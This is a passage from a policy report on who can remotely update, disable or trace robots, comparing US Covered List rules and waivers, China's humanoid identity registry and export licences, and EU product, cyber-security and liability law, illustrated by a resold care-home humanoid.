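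A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is made in the United States and, in general, domestic parts account for more than 65% of the cost of its components. A robot that an American company assembles in California from mostly imported motors could fail this test. Many other American robots may fail it too. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, repeats a Morgan Stanley estimate that the supply chain for Tesla's Optimus humanoid would cost nearly three times as much without China.

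A Chinese-owned company that built its robots in Ohio from American parts could satisfy the rule even if its engineers in China held the signing keys. The rule therefore poorly addresses the threat of remote takeover, which depends on who can send updates. The GUARD Act fits better because it is based on who produces or provides the robot and its software.

The Pentagon can correct some of these cases by granting a "conditional approval". Applicants must disclose their owners, the origin of every component and who is responsible for software updates. They must also submit a plan to manufacture in the United States. By late October at least seven companies had obtained approval, including Sweden's Husqvarna and South Korea's T-Robotics, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). *FCC Clears More Drones, Inverters, Robots From Covered List* (Mathur-Ashton,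 2026) reported further exemptions on 2 November.

### Can existing robots still get security fixes?

They can, at least until 1 January 2029, but only because the FCC made an exception.

Under a rule that took effect in December 2025, manufacturers can't make even routine changes to equipment on the Covered List, including software patches for models the FCC approved years earlier. If the FCC had applied this rule to robots, manufacturers couldn't have patched known security holes in existing foreign robots, leaving the robots easier for criminals and foreign governments to attack.

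The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), published the same day as the listing, suspends the rule for software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". These include security patches and updates that keep a robot working or compatible with other systems. The FCC doesn't say whether a new control model that adds tasks would qualify.

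Owners can keep their robots, and shops can keep selling models that the FCC had already approved, according to an accompanying fact sheet (FCC, 2026). The listing doesn't restrict federal agencies either. A Chinese vendor whose humanoid had approval before 28 July can therefore keep selling that model and updating every unit. The waiver doesn't require anyone to inspect an update for hidden functions before it reaches a robot.

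The FCC has thus left open the update channel that the security agencies consider dangerous. This was probably right, since hostile updates to robots are still hypothetical, while unpatched flaws already exist. But the listing does little about the robots already in American buildings, and mainly keeps new models from adding to their number.

Hardware repairs are harder because an approved robot must stay identical to the version the FCC authorised unless the FCC grants a separate waiver. On 22 October, the FCC granted the first such waiver for robots to the chip maker Intel, which may modify automated vehicles in its factories for a year, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). The FCC has proposed permanent rules for such changes but has not yet adopted them. It could also become stricter with older robot models. It has separately proposed stopping the import and marketing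 of "military-grade" foreign drones that already have approval (Pillsbury, 2026).

### Security or protection from competition?

Chinese officials and analysts see the restrictions as protectionism. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told Global Times in March that they reflected "mounting strategic anxiety" about Chinese competition and could hold back American innovation. In December 2025, Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, had accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security, though he was responding to a different listing.

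There is good evidence that the US action has an economic motive. John Moolenaar, who sponsored the GUARD Act, complained that subsidised Chinese robots were "possibly bankrupting our companies", according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026). Robbins, whose association has an interest in the outcome, told Congress that Chinese firms account for about 90% of humanoid shipments worldwide. And a promise to build a factory in Texas would help an application to the Pentagon, even though it does nothing to secure a robot's update server.

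The security problem remains even if the motive is protectionist, so both sides can be partly right. Yutong did have access to its buses, regardless of who benefits from the publicity. A buyer still has to decide how much control to give a distant company over machines in its building.

The objection that domestic vendors hold the same power is harder to answer. Agility Robotics, 1X and Boston Dynamics can all send software to robots after delivery, and a thief with an American signing key could do as much damage as one with a Chinese key. The US government can also put pressure on vendors. In 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple fought the order in public, and the government dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so the courts never settled whether a vendor must comply.

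An American hospital may reasonably prefer a vendor that can challenge such an order in open court. But to a hospital in Oslo, an American vendor is also foreign. A rule about where robots are made leaves both hospitals dependent on their vendors, so both would need protection that works whatever the vendor's nationality.

### What owners can do, and what it costs the vendor

A hospital could run the fleet platform on a server in its own building. Its robots would take their jobs from that server and keep working if the vendor's cloud went down or someone at the vendor ordered a shutdown. The hospital could also keep its maps and recordings to itself. But the vendor could no longer idle the robots by withholding jobs, and would find it harder to notice misuse. The hospital would also have to maintain the server, and might not do it well.

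Local servers don't prevent harmful updates, because the software still comes from the vendor. To guard against such updates, the robot could require a second signature from its owner, as Moran suggests for critical infrastructure. The hospital might install each update on two of its 40 robots and watch them for a week before approving it for the rest. If the update stopped those two immediately, the other 38 would still be running. But a hidden program that waited 30 days would pass this test, and nobody can determine everything a control model might do by reading its learned parameters. Security fixes would also reach most of the fleet a week late.

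Owner approval takes away much more of the vendor's control than a local server does. An owner who liked having help in the kitchen could refuse an update that stopped NEO from handling knives. Requiring consent only to loosen limits would prevent that refusal, but it would also let the vendor stop all the robots without consent, since stopping them is a tighter limit too, and this is exactly what the hospital fears.

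A better division might let the vendor block individual tasks immediately but require a second signature, from the customer or an independent safety body, to stop a whole fleet. A hostile vendor could still block medicine deliveries, but it couldn't leave 40 robots stopped in the corridors. The independent body would need staff available day and night, as DJI did for its unlocking requests, and its key would become a target for thieves.

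Disconnecting the robots entirely is the simplest protection, and the American Security Robotics Act accepts it for some federal users. Disconnection prevents remote commands and stops recordings from leaving over the internet, but it doesn't remove anything harmful already on the robot, such as a program that shuts it down on a set date. An attack that spreads between nearby robots might also reach a disconnected robot.

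The robot would also stop receiving security fixes. Unless it had an expiring licence like Spot's, the vendor would lose its remaining control over it, and the task limits would depend only on the rules still stored on the robot and the owner's willingness to keep them.

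## Making control a legal duty: China's robot registry and European product law

DJI could withdraw its geofences because no law required them, and most of the other controls in these cases were also voluntary. China and the European Union are now turning some controls into legal duties. China has focused on giving every robot a permanent identity. The EU sets safety and security requirements for the product, and anyone who substantially modifies a robot may have to meet them as if they had built it.

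### A 29-character identity for every humanoid

On 22 May 2026 a standards committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) launched a platform for tracking humanoids from design to recycling. Every humanoid is to keep the same unique code from manufacture to disposal, according to Global Times' *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry* (2026).

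The code has 29 characters. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) explains that the first two identify the country of origin, the next four the manufacturer, the next six the model and the last 17 the individual robot. Someone who comes across a humanoid in the street could scan the code with a phone and see who made the robot and when.

By the launch, more than 100 companies had joined and over 28,000 robots of more than 200 models had codes, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026). Economic Information Daily's *人形机器人拥有“身份证”* (2026) reports that Unitree has connected all its machines to the platform. But China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 alone, according to an official figure in Global Times (2026), so many robots probably had no code at launch.

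The scheme covers each stage of a robot's life:

| Stage | What the scheme records or requires |
|---|---|
| Manufacture | The code and model, with quality control throughout production |
| Sale and use in China | An entry for every humanoid in a product information system |
| Operation | Maintenance and working conditions, perhaps with live data on wear |
| Replacement of a key part | Authorisation, re-linking of the code and a new test |
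| A fault shared by many robots | Recall by the manufacturer |
| Scrapping | Deletion of stored data and removal of all links, with no refurbishing for resale |

The evidence for live data is weaker than for the rest. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* describes a continuous record of joint wear, battery condition, movement accuracy and software training. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) covers the same stages but doesn't mention a live feed. If robots send such data, the platform will show the state in detail how people use them.

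### Who must report a sale or a change?

It is unclear whether an owner who sells a working robot has to tell anyone. NewsGhana's *China Launches Digital ID System for All Humanoid Robots* says that the record stays with the robot when its owner changes, and that a buyer can check its history as with a used car. But the article is a second-hand account that gets the launch date wrong, and it doesn't mention a duty to report the new owner. Jiang's *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID* says that the guidelines apply to sellers and users as well as manufacturers, so such a duty is possible.

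Under the modification rule, a service company must get authorisation from the "managing party" before replacing a key part, then re-link the code and retest the robot afterwards. Economic Information Daily doesn't identify the managing party. If it is the manufacturer, the manufacturer could refuse independent repairers, as critics accused Deere of doing. As reported, the rule covers only parts, so an owner who installed a different control model on the original computer might not have to report it, even though this would change the robot's behaviour far more than a new knee motor would.

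In June the life-cycle rules were still a group standard, which Chinese industry bodies issue and companies adopt voluntarily, so Xinhua's summary of the scheme as "no code, no market access" overstates its legal force. A reseller who ignored the code might have broken no law, although a large customer could refuse to buy the robot. Guangming Daily reported that mandatory standards were in preparation.

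In early November MIIT published draft measures that would extend identity codes to all robots, including industrial ones, according to ITHome's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见* (2026). The draft relies on a voluntary national standard, which the measures would in effect make binding by citing it.

Manufacturers would have to mark each robot with a code before it left the factory and file the code within 20 working days, according to CFi.CN's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026). The code would have to be stored digitally and also appear in forms that people can read and machines can scan, and nobody should be able to alter or erase it. For robots already sold, manufacturers would file their own serial numbers. Each year, a manufacturer could normally request up to three times as many codes as the number of robots it made the year before, which should make it harder to stockpile spare codes. CFi.CN reports no duties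 for people who resell or modify a robot.

### Nine standards and one switch

On 2 December MIIT proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoids. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, gives their subjects:

- ethics
- electrical safety
- mechanical safety
- chargers
- electromagnetic compatibility
- cryptography
- sensitive personal data
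- data recording
- whole-machine management

The public could comment from 3 to 9 December. The ministry was asking only whether to start writing the standards, as unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準* (2026) points out. The ministry has allowed 18 months for each standard, according to RIA Novosti, so the drafters may not finish until mid-2028.

The proposed ethics standard has received the most attention. It would require humanoids to identify themselves as robots whenever they were switched on, and users to confirm any intimate contact in advance. Vendors couldn't design robots to encourage emotional dependence. The children who cried over Moxie show why this is a concern. Each robot would need a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an ethics incident to whoever was responsible.

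A user could also turn off the robot's emotional mode with one touch. Unlike an emergency stop or remote disablement, this would presumably leave the robot working, so one that was carrying a tray would keep carrying it.

None of the reports on the nine projects mentions a duty to build in remote disablement or a task allowlist. The standard on whole-machine management would be the obvious place for such a duty, and the cryptography standard might require signed software, but so far the reports give little more than each project's subject. Unitree, UBTECH and a third manufacturer, AgiBot, are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know what is practical, but they have an interest in keeping compliance costs low.

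An August draft from MIIT proposes at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including common rules for identifiers, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards committee also wants standards for geofencing, Guangming Daily reports. Geofencing could limit where a robot works, which an identity code can't do.

### Licences to leave China

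From 29 December 2026, China will also require exporters to get a licence for certain legged robots, because the government considers them useful for military reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

A four-legged robot needs a licence if it meets any one of several criteria, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies* (2026). They include weighing at least 80 kg with batteries, moving at 20 km/h, travelling 15 km, climbing a 30 cm obstacle, and communicating by radio or satellite. If the official definition of "radio" includes ordinary Wi-Fi, the rule would cover almost every robot dog on sale.

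Most humanoids are exempt from the export controls. UNN's *China is introducing export controls on certain robots* (2026) reports that two-legged robots need a licence only if someone could assemble them into a type that the rules cover. The controls on separate joints wouldn't affect Unitree's G1 either, because they apply only above 200 newton-metres of torque, far more than its strongest joint produces.

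The software rules are broader, covering operating systems, training systems and platforms that connect robots to the cloud, when these are designed specifically for legged robots of any kind. A company may therefore need a licence to export a humanoid's fleet platform but not the humanoid itself. If the authorities treat a remote update as an export of controlled software, a Chinese vendor might need permission to update robots it has already sold abroad.

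The commerce ministry promises to approve applications that meet its requirements, according to The Standard's *China to impose export controls on some legged robots, related items*. China's Export Control Law of 2020 also makes the foreign user promise not to change the use of a controlled item, or pass it on to anyone else, without official permission. Legally, this gives the government more control over resale than the identity code does, but Chinese officials would struggle to check whether the user had kept the promise once the robot is abroad.

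### What European law asks of a robot maker

The EU has no register of individual humanoids. It requires manufacturers to show that a product is safe before they sell it, and recent laws extend this requirement to software.

The Machinery Regulation of 2023 is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It excludes household appliances for domestic use, so it may not cover a home robot like NEO, but it should cover a humanoid in a warehouse or a care home. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that a machine needs to be safe, and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software is installed and collect evidence of any changes anyone makes to that software. A manufacturer could meet part of this requirement with signed software and a protected log.

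The regulation also comes close to requiring a task limit. If a machine's control system has "self-evolving" behaviour, the machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This would significantly restrict a Digit whose manufacturer defined its task as moving totes. But the manufacturer writes the definition, and a broad one such as "general help around the building" would restrict very little. Lawyers may also argue about whether the rule covers a control model that stopped learning before delivery.

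Someone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties. The change can be physical or digital, but it has to meet all of these conditions:

1. The original manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. The risk calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

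Ordinary repairs therefore don't make a mechanic a manufacturer. The regulation also exempts private individuals who modify their own machine for their own use, even though a homemade control model could be as dangerous as a reseller's.

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers products that connect to a network or another device. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer will have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Where technically feasible, it must keep these updates separate from those that change functions, which would let an owner accept a security fix without accepting new functions. Manufacturers that are closing down must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, their users. When Embodied closed, it described warning its users as a courtesy. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers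 have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.

The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. It gives users access to the data generated when they use a connected product, as long as the vendor can readily obtain it, and lets them share it with others, such as independent repairers. Customers who rent a robot count as users. Products new to the market after 12 September 2026 must make this data directly accessible where relevant and technically feasible. The Act doesn't give users any right to the control model or the signing keys, so access to a robot's data doesn't give them control of the robot.

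None of these laws requires a vendor to be able to disable a robot it has sold. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop on most machines, and some autonomous mobile machines also need a function that lets a supervisor stop them from a distance. That supervisor could work for the customer rather than the vendor.

### A second-hand humanoid in a care home

Suppose a manufacturer sells a humanoid robot to a European university for research in 2026. In early 2028 a reseller buys the robot, fits a new computer, installs a control model it has adapted for carrying meals and laundry, and sells the robot to a care home.

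Under the Machinery Regulation, the reseller would first have to decide whether its modification was substantial. The robot will now carry hot food among frail people, which probably creates new risks. If the reseller has to add sensors that stop the robot near a resident and connect them to the robot's safety controls, the reseller becomes the manufacturer. New balancing software could also make it the manufacturer if the robot then needs extra protection against falling over.

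The reseller would then have to assess the risks, test the robot, write instructions and declare under its own name that the robot meets the rules. It couldn't rely on the original declaration, which covered different software. If the learned model performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping the robot, an independent testing body may have to assess that system.

A reseller that wanted to avoid this might argue that the robot's existing protections were enough. It would have more trouble under the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines substantial modification more broadly. A change qualifies if it alters the purpose for which the product was assessed or affects whether the product meets the security requirements. The reseller would then have a manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, or for the whole robot if the change affected the security of the whole.

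The reseller would therefore have to supply security updates, normally for five years. This may be harder than testing the robot. The motor controllers could still be running the original vendor's software, which the reseller can't update without the vendor's signing key. A small company that refurbishes a few robots a year might spend more on five years of support than it earned from the sales. The law could push such companies out of the market, or some might sell the robots without complying.

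The Data Act would let the care home see its robot's data and share it with an investigator after an accident. But the act exempts many small manufacturers from having to provide this access, and a small reseller might qualify for the exemption.

If the robot scalded a resident, the EU's new Product Liability Directive would matter most. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it is liable as a manufacturer. The reseller could escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part its modification didn't affect, such as an original motor. It couldn't blame a free control model it had downloaded, because it chose to install it. The care home might also be liable under national law if its staff had used the robot carelessly.

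If the same sale took place in China, the reseller's duties would be less clear. The computer is probably a key part, so the life-cycle standard would require authorisation, re-linking of the code and a new test. But that standard was voluntary when the committee introduced it, and the draft measures of November appear to place duties only on manufacturers. China's Civil Code is clearer about liability for harm. An injured resident could claim from either the manufacturer or the seller of a defective product. If the seller had caused the defect, a manufacturer that paid could recover the money from the seller.

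| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers the robot? | The original manufacturer; the reseller re-links the code if it follows the standard | Nobody, because there is no register; the reseller marks the robot and signs a declaration |
| Who tests it? | The reseller, if the computer counts as a key part and it follows the standard | The reseller, sometimes with an independent body |
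| Who updates it? | Reports on the new rules give no clear answer | The reseller, normally for five years |
| Who answers for harm? | The manufacturer or the seller, who can then settle the cost between them | Mainly the reseller, and perhaps the care home |

The European column assumes that the modification is substantial, which the reseller may dispute. Both columns also assume an honest reseller. A thief who sold the robot for cash wouldn't re-link the code or sign a declaration, and the care home might discover this only after an accident.

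### Tracing a robot and controlling it

After the resident's injury, an investigator in China could scan the robot's code and find its manufacturer, model and perhaps repair history. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the standards committee, told Economic Information Daily that without reliable data it is hard to tell whether an accident came from a user's mistake or a defective product. The Next Web adds that the code gives investigators a starting point but doesn't establish who is responsible.

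Starting with the code may be misleading, because it identifies the robot's body, while most of what the robot does depends on its control model. If the reseller never recorded the new computer, investigators would trace the robot to a manufacturer that had nothing to do with the software. The European requirement that a machine identify its safety software is more useful here, as long as the replacement computer can do this too.

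A register can also prevent later accidents. If the reseller had modified 50 robots in the same way, a complete register would help officials find and recall the other 49. Some people may also behave better if they expect investigators to trace them, especially companies that could lose their reputation and licence. DJI made a similar argument for relying on Remote ID. The identifier doesn't stop the first accident in either case, because nothing in the robot checks the register before it acts.

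Remote controls can work sooner, but the robot in the care home would no longer receive the original vendor's commands. The code would still be on its body, and an inspector could read it without relying on the vendor or the new software. A register is therefore most useful for robots that a vendor has lost control of, provided the records are up to date and the code hasn't been removed.

A government could use its register to control robots by forbidding vendors to update or serve unregistered ones, or by making each robot's software licence expire unless its registration was valid. There are no reports that China has proposed this. Such a rule would make stolen and secretly modified robots harder to use, except those that run offline on their own software. It would also let anyone who ran the register, or broke into it, stop robots from many manufacturers at once. American officials see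 the same danger, on a smaller scale, in a single vendor's update server.
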